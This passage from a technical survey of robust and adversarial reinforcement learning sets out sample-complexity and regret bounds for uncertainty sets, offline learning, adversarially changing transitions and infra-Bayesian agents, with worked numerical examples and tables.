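KL sets also magnify rare events. Early upper bounds for them included a factor of e raised to the effective horizon, or e¹⁰⁰ at γ = 0.99. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, give much tighter bounds, which depend on the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal model, p_min. If σ is below both p_min and (1−γ)², the KL problem needs no more samples than the ordinary one. For radii from 1−γ up to ln(1/p_min), the lower bound is the ordinary rate multiplied by the largest of

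1,  σe^σ/(1−γ)  and  σ²(1−γ)/p_min

The last term has no counterpart in ordinary reinforcement learning, where an event with a probability of one in a million has little effect on the average return. In a KL set with σ = 1 and γ = 0.99, an event that rare can raise the amount of data needed to 10,000 times the ordinary amount.

When σ reaches ln(1/p_min), the adversary can force the worst possible next state every time, because moving all the probability to an outcome with nominal probability p₀ requires a radius of ln(1/p₀). Only the worst possible path then matters, so the learner just needs to know which transitions are possible. This takes about 1/p_min samples per state-action pair, apart from logarithmic factors, regardless of ε and the horizon. If p_min is 0.01, a learner that draws 1,000 samples from a pair has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of missing a transition with that probability.

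The table compares the rates at γ = 0.99, with p_min = 0.01 for the KL sets. All figures omit constants and logarithmic factors.

| Uncertainty set | Radius | Samples needed, compared with an ordinary MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | up to 0.01 | The same |
| Total variation | 0.1 | One tenth |
| Total variation | 0.5 | One fiftieth |
| Chi-squared | 1 | About 100 times as many |
| KL | up to 0.0001 | The same |
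| KL | 1 | About 300 times as many |
| KL | 4 | About 5,000 times as many |
| KL | 4.6 or more | About 100 per state-action pair, whatever the error |

The sudden drop in the last row is another case of a target that needs little data but that few designers would want. Above the threshold, the policy treats a one-in-a-hundred accident as certain to happen at every opportunity.

Wang and colleagues' upper and lower bounds differ by at most a factor of about 10 at this discount factor when p_min is at least 1−γ. The gap can be much larger for rarer transitions.

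### Long-run averages

For a process that runs indefinitely, designers often maximise the average reward per step instead of the discounted return. This objective has no effective horizon, so the bias span takes its place. The bias span is the largest difference in total reward between two starting states, after subtracting the long-run average at each step. A large span means that recovering from a bad start takes many steps or loses a lot of reward.

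Yang, Chen and Chi (2026), in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, establish the sample complexity for total variation sets. Let H₀ be the span of the best policy in the nominal model and H_σ its counterpart in the robust problem. The best robust average is at most σH₀ below the best nominal average, so a designer who tolerates an error ε larger than this can solve the ordinary, non-robust problem. For example, with H₀ = 20 and σ = 0.001, this applies to any error well above 0.02 per step. In this case, the required number of samples is proportional to SA × min{H₀, H_σ}/ε².

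For smaller errors the rate becomes

SA × (min{H₀, H_σ} + σH_σ²) / ε²

so robustness to total variation can now cost extra data, whereas in the discounted problem it never did. The difference comes partly from how the two papers define the set. Yang and colleagues allow the radius to be smaller than σ for some state-action pairs. If it equals σ everywhere, the argument about diverted probability limits H_σ to 1/σ, and the extra term is at most H_σ. If the adversary is weaker in some places, the span can be much larger. With H₀ = 100, H_σ = 1,000 and σ = 0.01, the expression in brackets is 10,100, compared with 100 for the ordinary problem.

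These results assume that, under every stationary policy and every kernel in the set, the process eventually settles into a single group of states that it keeps revisiting. Lu, Chen and Si (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, weaken this assumption. They require only that some policy can get from any state to any other, excluding states that the process eventually leaves for good. Their guarantee also covers KL and Wasserstein sets, and sets in which the adversary's choices for different actions are linked. The drawback is a rate of SA × H_σ²/(p_min²ε²), where the factor 1/p_min² is 10,000 when p_min = 0.01.

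### Learning from logged data

In medicine or logistics, the learner often has only a record of past decisions. Rarely chosen actions have few observations, so some will look good by luck, and a learner that uses its estimates without correction will tend to choose them. Offline reinforcement learning, which works from a fixed dataset, usually guards against this by valuing each action at the low end of the range consistent with the data. A robust learner also has to allow for changes in the environment after the records end, and researchers call this combination double pessimism.

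Suppose a warehouse has to choose one of three suppliers. A delivered 90% of 900 orders on time, B delivered all of its 10 orders on time, and C delivered 95% of 900. The policy's designer makes two deductions from each supplier's on-time rate. The first accounts for limited data. A 95% lower confidence limit from Hoeffding's inequality subtracts 0.04 for A and C, which have 900 orders each, and 0.39 for B, which has 10. The second accounts for future change. The designer allows for a drop of 0.10 for A and B, and 0.30 for C because it relies on a route that may close.

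| Supplier | Observed rate | After allowing for thin data | After allowing for change only | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

Supplier C ranks first if the only deduction is for limited data, and supplier B ranks first if the only deduction is for change. Supplier A ranks first only with both deductions. More records would shrink the deduction for limited data towards zero but leave the deduction for change the same.

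In a full MDP, the learner builds a confidence set of nominal models that fit the data and surrounds each with its own uncertainty set. It then looks for the policy with the best worst-case performance over all these environments. The confidence set serves the same purpose as the data-driven sets of the previous section. The surrounding sets account for a change in the environment that no amount of old data could reveal.

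Pessimism cannot make up for missing records, so every guarantee assumes some coverage. The simplest assumption is that each state-action pair makes up at least a fraction μ of the data. Shi and colleagues show that their rates then hold with 1/μ in place of SA. With 100 states and 10 actions, evenly spread records give μ = 1/1,000 and the same rate as a generative model. If the rarest pair accounts for one record in 100,000, the learner needs 100 times as much data.

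Under a weaker assumption, the records need to cover only the situations that the best robust policy would encounter in each environment in the uncertainty set. P²MPO, a doubly pessimistic method that Blanchet and coauthors published in 2023, relies on this assumption. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives its rate for total variation sets as C × H⁴S²A/ε², where H is the number of steps in an episode and C measures how much more often the best robust policy visits a situation than the records do. *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) reports that the rate for KL sets includes a factor of e^H, which is about 500 million for episodes of 20 steps.

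In ordinary offline learning, the records need to cover only what a good policy would do in the environment that produced them. A robust guarantee also requires records that cover what the policy would do after the environment changes. Records from a warehouse that never ran out of stock contain no evidence about handling a shortage, even though the uncertainty set may have been meant to include shortages. The designer can count how often each situation appears in the data, but cannot tell from the counts which situations will matter after the change.

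### A state that training never visits

A learner that collects its own data can seek out the situations it knows least about, but only if the training environment leads to them. Lu and colleagues use an example with two states and two actions to prove that this limit can make a robust policy impossible to learn.

The reward is 1 per step in the good state and 0 in the bad state. Each episode starts in the good state and lasts three steps. In training, the process never leaves the good state. From the bad state, one action leads back to the good state with probability p and the other with a smaller probability q. The problem has two versions, which differ only in which action has probability p. The uncertainty set has total variation radius σ, with σ no larger than q.

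In the worst case, the process moves from the good state to the bad one with probability σ. A policy's robust value therefore depends on what it does in the bad state, but training provides no information about which action is right there. With σ = 0.1, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the best policy has a robust value of 2.79, while a policy that takes the wrong action in the bad state has 2.71. The learner can only guess, however many episodes it trains for, so in at least one of the two versions it loses an average of at least 0.04 per episode compared with the best robust policy.

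Regret here means the total shortfall in robust value, relative to the best robust policy, over K episodes. Chaining copies of the example into longer episodes gives a lower bound on regret proportional to σ × H × K. If a learner improves, its regret grows more slowly than K, so this bound shows that learning can't be guaranteed in general. The training environment never changes in this example, unlike in problems where an adversary replaces it between episodes.

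A generative model removes the difficulty, because the learner can sample transitions from the bad state directly. The result therefore applies to physical systems and to simulators that always start from the same state, but not to simulators that can start an episode from any state.

The regret in this example also does not appear during training, where every policy earns the full 3 points in every episode. It measures how badly prepared the policy is for a change in the environment. If the environment is the same in deployment as in training, the learner loses no points.

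Even if the training process can reach the bad state, learning about it can take an impractical number of episodes. Lu and colleagues point out that the process could enter it with a probability of only 2^−H, which is about one transition in a million for H = 20. An earlier paper had claimed that regret grows only with √K if the training environment can reach every state, but Lu and colleagues found an error in its proof.

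### When the worst state is worth nothing

The example is hard because the right action in the bad state still yields some reward. Lu and colleagues therefore assume that the lowest optimal robust value of any state is zero and that episodes start in a state with a higher value. They call this the vanishing minimal value assumption. It holds, for instance, if there is a failure state that gives no reward and the process never leaves, such as a robot lying broken on the floor.

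The adversary's best move is then to send as much probability as it can to a worthless state, where the learner's choices make no difference to the score. Suppose an action leads to states worth 10 and 6 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and σ = 0.1. The adversary moves 0.1 from the better state to one worth zero, which leaves 0.5 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 7.4. The same number comes from a calculation that uses only the two states seen in training:

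1. Let the adversary raise each probability by a factor of at most 1/(1−σ). The state worth 6 then gets a probability of 0.444, and the average is 8.22.
2. Multiply by 1−σ, which gives 7.4.

Lu and colleagues prove that the two calculations agree whenever the lowest value is zero. The learner can therefore compute robust values without visiting states that only the adversary can reach.

Their algorithm estimates the transition probabilities from past episodes, adds a bonus to the robust value of actions it has rarely tried, and acts on these optimistic values. Its regret grows at most as √(min{H, 1/σ} × H²SAK). It finds a policy within ε of the best after about

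min{H, 1/σ} × H²SA / ε²

episodes. At σ = 0 this is the best possible rate for an ordinary MDP. With H = 100 and σ = 0.1, it is a tenth of that rate, the same saving as with a generative model.

A designer could make the assumption true by adding a failure state to the model. This doesn't affect an ordinary MDP, because the process never reaches that state, but in a robust MDP the adversary can send the process there. In the two-state example, the adversary would always choose the failure state, which is worse, over the bad state, so a wrong action in the bad state would no longer count as regret. The learner would meet its guarantee and still not know what to do if the bad state occurred after deployment.

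### A guarantee for stock control

Lu and colleagues apply the result to a shop that orders a single product over H periods. The state is the stock level, which is negative when customers are waiting for goods. The shop holds at most I items, orders at most Q at a time and can have a backlog of up to B. It pays a fixed cost per order, plus costs for held stock and unmet demand. Lu and colleagues rescale these costs so that each period's reward lies between 0 and 1. If the backlog exceeds B, the shop enters a failure state and earns nothing for the remaining periods.

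The distribution of demand after deployment may differ from the one in training by a total variation distance of σ. Since the next stock level follows from the current level, the order and the demand, its distribution shifts by no more than σ either. The failure state satisfies the vanishing minimal value assumption, so the algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best robust one after about

min{H, 1/σ} × H²(I + B)Q / ε²

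episodes. The largest possible demand doesn't appear in the formula.

For a shop with I = 20, B = 10, Q = 10 and H = 100, with a radius of 0.1 and an error of 0.1, the estimate is 3 billion episodes, ignoring constant factors. No shop could collect that many by trading, so the policy would have to be trained in a simulator.

The set is also wider than changes in demand justify. It covers every shift of σ in the distribution of the next stock level, including jumps from a full shelf to the failure state that no demand could cause. At σ = 0.1, the adversary can force failure with 10% probability in every period, so no policy can guarantee more than about 9 of the 100 available units of reward. A real shop that exceeds its backlog limit would also normally recover. The theorem shows that the shop can learn the best robust policy for this model, but the low guarantee comes largely from how the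 model treats failure.

### Other ways round the impossibility result

Later work looks for conditions that hold in more problems. The table lists the main results for learning by interaction, omitting logarithmic factors and smaller terms.

| Uncertainty set | Condition | Upper bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | The lowest robust value is zero | √(min{H, 1/σ} H²SAK) |
| Probabilities at most 1/(1−σ) times nominal | The discount factor is at most 1−σ | √(min{H, 1/σ} H²SAK) |
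| Total variation or chi-squared | The worst case visits no state more than C times as often as training does | √(C H⁴S³AK) |
| Chi-squared | None stated | √(H⁴(1+σ)SAK) |
| KL | Every possible transition has a probability of at least p_min | √(H⁴e^(2H²)SAK / (p_min σ²)) |

The second row is another result of Lu and colleagues. Like a KL set, a limit on the ratio of probabilities rules out transitions that are impossible in training, so the adversary cannot reach a state that is unreachable in training. The third row is for ORBIT, a family of algorithms. In the two-state example, C is infinite because training never visits the bad state.

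The last two rows come from Ghosh and colleagues, who wanted to avoid assumptions about failure states or visits because a designer can rarely check such assumptions in advance. Their KL result still needs a minimum transition probability. Its bound also contains the factor e^(2H²), which exceeds 10⁸⁶ for episodes of only 10 steps, so the result proves that learning is possible but doesn't usefully estimate how long it takes.

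Their chi-squared bound has no such factor. A simple example casts doubt on their argument that chi-squared sets avoid the problem of rarely visited states. Suppose an episode of 100 steps begins with up to 50 flips of a fair coin. The first tails leads to a safe state that gives a reward of 1 per step from then on. After 50 heads in a row, the process reaches a junction where one action leads to the safe state and the other to a state that gives no reward. A chi-squared set of radius 1 allows the coin to land heads every time, so in the worst case the process always reaches the junction, and the wrong action there reduces the total reward by 49.

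In training, the process reaches the junction about once in 10¹⁵ episodes. Until then the learner has to guess, and its regret averages about 25 per episode in at least one of the two versions of the problem. After 10¹² episodes this adds up to about 25 trillion, whereas the formula in the table gives 0.15 trillion before constants and logarithms. Longer chains of coin flips widen this gap without limit, so the bound cannot hold in general unless its constants grow with the horizon. Keeping impossible transitions impossible is therefore not enough, because an adversary that multiplies small probabilities at every step can make a very rare path certain.

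ORBIT's ratio C measures this difficulty directly and is about 10¹⁵ in the coin example. The lower bound on regret is proportional to √(CK), so if a learner can interact only with its training environment, the states that will matter after deployment need to come up reasonably often in that environment.

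## Learning when an adversary changes the environment every episode

In the online problem, the adversary changes the environment while the learner is still learning, whereas in the last section's sampling problems the training environment stayed fixed and the adversary affected only how the policy was scored. The online problem describes a learner that shares its environment with others, such as a car in traffic or a network under attack. Theorists ask whether such a learner can eventually do as well as the best fixed policy. In general, the number of episodes this takes grows exponentially with episode length.

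### The online problem

Learning takes K episodes of H steps each. Every episode has three stages:

1. The adversary picks a kernel Pₖ, and possibly the rewards too, without showing them to the learner.
2. The learner commits to a policy πₖ and runs it.
3. The learner sees the states it visited and the rewards it earned, but not what other actions would have led to.

In this problem, regret usually means the shortfall from the best fixed policy in hindsight:

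max over π of [ R(π, P₁) + … + R(π, P_K) ] − [ R(π₁, P₁) + … + R(π_K, P_K) ]

R is now the undiscounted total reward of an episode. The comparison policy is fixed and faces the same sequence of environments as the learner, but it is chosen with knowledge of the whole sequence. Learning succeeds if regret grows more slowly than K, because the average shortfall per episode then goes to zero.

Matching the best fixed policy in hindsight can be much more demanding than achieving the max-min value. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) gives the example of a rock-paper-scissors opponent who plays rock for the first half of K games and paper for the second half. Always playing paper wins the first half and ties the second, for a total of K/2. The max-min strategy plays each of the three moves with equal probability and earns zero on average.

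### Why changing rewards are manageable

Suppose first that the adversary can change only the rewards. The probability that a policy visits a given state and takes a given action at a given step is then the same in every episode. These probabilities make up the policy's occupancy measure. The policy's expected return is the sum of the rewards weighted by these probabilities, so it is linear in the occupancy measure.

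The learner can therefore search over occupancy measures instead of policies:

1. Run the policy that corresponds to the current occupancy measure.
2. Estimate the reward of each state-action pair. If the learner visits a pair with probability 0.2 and earns 1 there, the estimate is 1/0.2 = 5. Pairs it did not visit get zero. The estimate is right on average, since 0.2 × 5 = 1.
3. Shift the occupancy measure a little towards pairs with high estimates, staying within the set of measures that some policy can produce.

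This works because the set in the third step is the same in every episode. If the learner does not know the transitions, it also has to estimate this set from data.

*Closing the Horizon Gap in Policy Optimization for Adversarial MDPs* (2026) gives current regret rates for a related method that adjusts the policy directly. With S possible states at each step and A actions, the method's regret against the best fixed policy is about √(H²SAK) when transitions are known and H is no larger than A, which matches the lower bound. When transitions are unknown, its regret is about H²S√(AK), the best rate known. Both rates leave out logarithmic factors and smaller terms.

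### What breaks when transitions change

An adversary that controls the transitions can make the same policy reach a state with probability 90% in one episode and 10% in the next. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026) point out in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* that the comparison policy then no longer has a single occupancy measure. The set of achievable measures also changes from one episode to the next, so the learner has no fixed set to search.

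The best fixed policy may also need memory when the transitions change. If only the rewards change, a policy's average return over all episodes equals its return in an ordinary MDP with the average rewards, so there is an optimal policy that is Markov, meaning it uses only the current state and step. Transitions can't be averaged in this way because the return is not linear in them.

In the two-kernel example from the first section, suppose each episode has five rounds and the adversary uses each kernel in half of the episodes. Every fixed Markov policy reaches the good state 2.5 times per episode on average, while the policy that learns from its first round reaches it 4.5 times. *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the learner with the best history-dependent policy.

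### A computational barrier

Even a learner that sees every kernel may be unable to compute what to do. Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues (2013) prove this in *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* by a reduction from the noisy parity problem. A parity function indicates whether the number of ones in certain secret positions of a bit string is odd or even. The learner sees a string, predicts its label and then learns the true label, which may sometimes differ from the parity function's output. It aims to predict almost as well as the best parity function.

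The reduction turns each string into a route-finding episode:

1. The route has two parallel lanes, A and B, and starts in lane A. It passes one junction for every bit.
2. If the bit is 1, the traveller may stay in the lane or switch. If it is 0, the traveller has to stay.
3. Ending in lane A costs 1 if the true label is "odd", and ending in lane B costs 1 if it is "even". Everything else is free.

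One fixed policy switches lanes at the secret positions whenever it can and stays in its lane elsewhere. It switches once for every 1 in those positions, so it ends in lane B exactly when the number of 1s there is odd. With the string 10101 and secret positions 1 and 3, it switches twice and ends in lane A. The policy has a loss of 1 exactly when the parity function gets the label wrong. A fast learner with low regret against the best fixed policy would therefore solve noisy parity quickly.

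Noisy parity has no known fast solution, and cryptographers have built schemes on its presumed difficulty. Unlike the lower bounds on regret below, the barrier assumes that noisy parity is hard. It doesn't depend on hidden transitions, because the traveller sees the available routes before setting out.

The reduction works only if the adversary controls both the routes and the costs. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues give an efficient method for adversarial routes with costs drawn from a fixed distribution. They also give one for an adversary that controls both but uses only a small number of distinct graphs. Its regret is proportional to the number of graphs times √K, up to logarithmic factors.

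Another of their results covers a single run of T steps, without episodes, in which the influence of past states fades quickly. Under any fixed policy, each step must shrink the distance between any two state distributions to at most e^(−1/τ) times its previous value. If the learner sees each transition kernel after acting, its regret against the best of N candidate policies is at most (4 + 2τ²)√(T ln N) + ln N. With τ = 5 and 1,000 candidates, about two million steps are enough to bring the average regret down to 0.1 per step, regardless of the number of states.

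### An information barrier

If the learner sees only its own states and rewards, computing power is no longer the main obstacle. Tian and coauthors proved in 2021 that regret against the best fixed policy can then be exponential in H. Schlisselberg and colleagues extend the construction to any number of actions. It works like a combination lock:

1. There is a secret sequence of H actions and there are two states, one good and one bad. The episode starts in the good state.
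2. The process stays in the good state only while the learner plays the secret sequence. After one wrong action it is in the bad state until the episode ends.
3. At every step of every episode, the adversary decides at random which of the two visible states is the good one.
4. A learner that ends in the good state has a slightly better than even chance of a reward. Otherwise its chance is exactly even.

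Because of the random relabelling, the visible states look like coin flips and give no information about which actions were right. The learner can only try complete sequences and compare how often each one leads to reward. With 4 actions and 10 steps, there are about a million sequences. The comparison policy plays the secret sequence and doesn't need to know which state is good. If the learner saw the full kernel after each episode, it could identify the sequence after one episode.

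Liu, Wang and Jin consider an opponent that doesn't react to the learner. Before each episode of H steps, it picks at random from only H unknown Markov policies, so the learner faces at most H different environments. The learner sees the opponent's actions but not which policy produced them. Over K episodes, the learner's regret against the best fixed Markov policy can still be on the order of min{K, 2^H}/H. For episodes of 30 steps, the average regret may not fall for the first billion episodes.

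Their proof shows that such a game can simulate an MDP in which a hidden variable, drawn at the start of each episode, determines the environment's behavior. Learning in these MDPs was already known to require exponentially many episodes. If the opponent reveals its policy after each episode, Liu, Wang and Jin reduce the regret against Markov policies to about √(H⁴S²AK), but regret against history-dependent policies can still be exponential.

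Wang and colleagues settle the case in which the adversary may choose any kernel and the comparison policy may use memory. Their algorithm has a regret of about √((SA)^H K), and they prove a matching lower bound. This regret grows more slowly than K, so learning is possible in principle. With S = 10, A = 4 and H = 10, however, reducing the average regret to 0.1 takes about 10¹⁸ episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Simulating them at a million episodes per second would take more than 30,000 years.

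The table compares this case with easier ones for a problem of the same size. The last column leaves out constants and most logarithms.

| What the adversary changes | What the learner sees | Comparison policy | Regret | Episodes for an average regret of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Its own states and rewards | Best fixed policy | H²S√(AK) | 400 million |
| Rewards and transitions | All rewards and the full kernel, afterwards | Best fixed Markov policy | √(H³SK ln A) | 1.4 million |
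| Rewards and transitions | Its own rewards and the full kernel, afterwards | Best fixed Markov policy | √(H³S²AK ln A) | 55 million |
| Rewards and transitions | Its own states and rewards | Best fixed Markov policy | √(A^H SK) | At least 1 billion |
| Rewards and transitions | Its own states and rewards | Best fixed history-dependent policy | √((SA)^H K) | 10¹⁸ |

Doubling the episode length to 20 steps multiplies the figure in the first row by 16 and the figure in the fourth by about a million, although the two look similar at 10 steps.

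The second row looks easy because it leaves out computation. Its method keeps a weight for each of the roughly 10⁶⁰ deterministic Markov policies in this small problem.

### Limiting the total change

The problem becomes easier if we assume that the environment is mostly stable. In a corruption model, every kernel is a base kernel plus some deviation, and C is the total deviation over all K episodes. Jin and coauthors proved in 2023 that regret against the best fixed policy can be kept to about √K + C, even if the rewards change arbitrarily. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) write in *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* that the 2023 method adapts to how much the transitions change without knowing this in advance.

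If K is one million and the adversary completely replaces one transition step in 1,000 of the episodes, C is about 1,000. Without factors of S, A and H, the bound is then about 2,000, or 0.002 per episode. If the adversary replaces one step in every episode, C is about one million and the bound no longer guarantees that the average regret shrinks. Because the bound depends on the total change, it is not useful for a network in which an attacker always controls one router, even if the rest of the network is perfectly predictable.

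### Confining the adversary to a few steps

Schlisselberg and colleagues study an adversary that may choose any transitions, but only at Λ fixed steps of each episode. The transitions at all other steps are unknown but never change.

The method restores a fixed set for the learner to search by separating the steps whose transitions the adversary can change from the steps whose transitions are stable. Suppose a robot goes through a door at step 3, and the adversary sets the probability that the door leads to each of two rooms. The robot's policy reaches the charger with probability 0.9 from the first room and 0.2 from the second. If the door leads to the first room with probability 0.7 in one episode and 0.1 in the next, the overall chance of reaching the charger falls from 0.69 to 0.27. The 0.9 and the 0.2 stay the same because they depend only on the policy and the stable transitions.

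The learner therefore tracks how likely each state and action would be given each possible outcome of the adversarial steps. Schlisselberg and colleagues call these probabilities a conditioned occupancy measure. The set of possible measures is the same in every episode, so the learner can search it as it would if only the rewards changed. The probability of each outcome varies from episode to episode, and the learner includes it in its estimate of the rewards.

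The regret against the best history-dependent policy is about

H√(S^(2Λ+1) A^(Λ+1) K) + H²S√(AK)

The number of episodes required grows exponentially only in the number of adversarial steps. With S = 10 states, A = 4 actions and a horizon of H = 10, reaching an average regret of 0.1 takes about a billion episodes with one adversarial step and about 75 billion with two separate ones. Each adversarial step after the second multiplies the number of episodes by about S²A, or 400.

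If the adversarial steps are consecutive and the comparison policy is Markov, the learner can treat them as one decision. The first term then becomes H√(S³A^(Λ+1)K), which grows by a factor of only √A with each additional adversarial step. But the algorithm for this version is computationally inefficient.

Both algorithms need to know which steps are adversarial. A learner that doesn't know them can run one copy of the algorithm for every possible set of adversarial steps and learn which copy does best. With two adversarial steps among ten, there are about 40 candidates. Only the copy in use gets feedback from an episode, so the learner must spend some episodes on copies chosen at random. As a result, its regret grows as K^(2/3) instead of √K. Schlisselberg and colleagues doubt that this rate is the best possible.

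### Competing with the max-min value

The other approach still allows a powerful adversary but compares the learner with a weaker benchmark. It treats the environment's possible behaviours as an opponent's moves in a stochastic game, and the learner only has to earn the game's max-min value v* per episode on average. Its regret over K episodes is Kv* minus its total reward. In rock-paper-scissors v* is zero, so a learner that plays each move with equal probability has no expected regret, even against an opponent who always plays rock.

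In this approach, the opponent's available moves again act as an uncertainty set. An opponent that chooses its moves independently in each state corresponds to a state-rectangular set, so the max-min value satisfies a Bellman equation. V-learning uses this structure by running a separate bandit algorithm in each state at each step. Each algorithm learns which action has the highest payoff, even if an adversary sets the payoffs. The payoff is the immediate reward plus the current estimate of the next state's value. The learner doesn't need a model of the transitions or the opponent.

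If the learner sees the opponent's moves, its regret against v* over K episodes can grow as slowly as √K. Tian and coauthors showed that V-learning's regret grows no faster than K^(2/3) when the learner can't see those moves, and the best known lower bound for that setting is √K. After a million episodes, ignoring constants, the average regret per episode is 0.01 at the K^(2/3) rate and 0.001 at the √K rate.

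Liu, Luo and colleagues use as their standard a max-min value that restricts the opponent, in each state, to the policies it actually used there. Against the opponent who switches from rock to paper, the best mixture under this restriction is paper two thirds of the time and scissors one third, which earns at least 1/3 per game against either move. This is more than the ordinary max-min value of 0 but less than the 1/2 earned by the best fixed move in hindsight. If the opponent never changes its policy, the standard equals the return of the best fixed policy.

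Their algorithm restarts V-learning when it detects a change. Its regret against this adjusted value is about

min{ √K + (DK)^(1/3), √(LK) }

where D measures how much the opponent's policies vary and L is the number of times it switches. With K at one million, an opponent that switches ten times costs the learner about 3,200, compared with 10,000 for one that varies constantly. The learner doesn't need to know D or L.

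A designer who controls the adversary during training can pursue the max-min objective more directly. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, study systems with continuous states and a safety constraint, such as a car merging into a lane. In each episode, their algorithm chooses the learner's policy using an optimistic estimate of the dynamics and the adversary's policy using a pessimistic one. They prove that the total shortfall in worst-case return grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The bound contains a constant raised to the power H, and it doesn't apply when the opponent chooses its own actions during training.

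### Hypotheses that are sets of environments

A Bayesian learner starts with a list of possible environments and a probability for each. Its guarantees normally require the true environment to be on the list, which is implausible if the environment contains people or other machines as complex as the learner. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a framework in which each hypothesis is a set of environments. One hypothesis might be that an action succeeds between 40% and 80% of the time, with no assumption about what determines the exact rate. The true environment only has to belong to one of these sets, so nobody has to describe it completely.

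Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, set out the mathematics for finite problems. Each member of a hypothesis is a probability distribution μ over histories, together with a weight λ and an offset b. If f is the return, the hypothesis assigns it the lower expectation

min over (λ, μ, b) of [ λ E_μ(f) + b ]

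Before any observations, λ = 1 and b = 0, so the learner follows the ordinary worst-case rule and picks the policy whose minimum expected value over the set of environments is highest. Each environment in the set still averages over any uncertainty that the learner can express as probabilities.

The weight and the offset become important when the learner observes something. Suppose there are two models, and a warning light may come on:

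- If the light stays off, the return is 1 under both models.
- If it comes on, a safe action returns 0.4. A risky action returns 0.6 under the first model and 0 under the second.
- The light comes on with probability 0.9 under the first model and 0.1 under the second.

Before the light comes on, planning to take the risky action has a value of 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.64 under the first model and 0.9 under the second, so its worst case is 0.64. The worst case of planning to play safe is 0.46, so the risky plan is better.

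Now the light comes on. A learner that conditions each model separately and takes the worst case gives the risky action a value of 0 and the safe action 0.4, so it abandons its plan. The infra-Bayesian update avoids this reversal:

1. Multiply each model's weight by the probability it gave to the observation, which gives 0.9 and 0.1.
2. Add to each offset the expected return from the branches that did not happen. The offsets become 0.1 and 0.9.
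3. Rescale, so that a return of 0 always has a value of 0 and a return of 1 always has a value of 1.

Before rescaling, the lower expectations are 0.46 for the safe action and 0.64 for the risky one, as in the original plan. After rescaling, they are 0.4 and 0.6. The second model has little influence because it gave the light a low probability and because most of its return came from the branch where the light stayed off. If each hypothesis contains a single environment, the rule reduces to Bayes' rule.

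Appel and Kosoy published a regret bound in 2025 that Liu, Luo and colleagues describe as growing with √K against the max-min value. This is slower growth than V-learning's K^(2/3), but the bound is for games in which the opponent sees the learner's current action before it moves. Suppose the learner opens one of two doors and the opponent decides which one hides a prize of 1. The max-min value is 0.5 if the opponent must decide before seeing which door the learner opens, and 0 if it can decide afterwards, which the learner can match without learning anything. Liu, Luo and colleagues therefore consider it still open whether K^(2/3) can be improved for simultaneous moves.

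### A first infra-Bayesian agent

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept agent of this kind. It handles stateless problems, in which an action earns a reward but doesn't affect the next situation. As a check, they gave it hypotheses without ambiguity on four two-armed bandits, and its choices exactly matched those of a Bayesian agent.

In the next test, the first arm pays off with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process picks new values at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always chooses the second arm, which pays off with a probability of at least 0.4. In the worst case, it earns 0.3 less per step than the better arm would, while an agent that always chooses the first arm can earn 0.5 less. This is weak evidence for the method, because the Bayesian agents in the comparison were each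 certain of a single pair of values. The paper acknowledges that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm.

Another task is a version of Newcomb's problem. The agent can take only a closed box, or take both the closed box and a second box containing $1. A predictor has put $10 in the closed box if it expects the agent to take only that one. Taking one box is the better policy if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, and the agent chose correctly at every level of accuracy. The agent already knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so the task involved no learning.

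In the last task, one arm gives a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the arm that gives rewards more often also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to being in a risky world. The table gives the median regret against a policy that knows the true world, for agents that choose the action they currently value most.

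| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

When most worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. When most worlds were safe, its median regret was about 100 times that of the Bayesian agent. A regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 pulls of the worse arm, at 0.4 per pull. The agent apparently identified the higher-reward arm and then avoided it in case it was the trap, so it collected almost no evidence that the arm was safe.

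Because these tasks have no states, they don't test whether the approach handles changing transitions. The agent also works only with small sets of hypotheses. Aryal and colleagues note that its regret still grows in proportion to time.

### If the environment turns out to be benign

The guarantees differ most in what they promise when the feared adversary never appears.

| What the guarantee assumes or compares with | If the kernel never changes | If it changes in every episode |
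|---|---|---|
| Any adversary, best fixed policy | Approaches the best policy, but the proven rate is still exponential in H | The same |
| Limited corruption, best fixed policy | Approaches the best policy at a rate of √K | No useful guarantee if the changes are large |
| Λ adversarial steps, best fixed policy | Approaches the best policy, but the proven rate still allows for Λ adversarial steps | No guarantee if other steps change too |
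| Max-min value | Only the max-min value | The max-min value |
| Max-min value over the opponent's actual policies | Approaches the best policy at a rate of √K | At least the max-min value |

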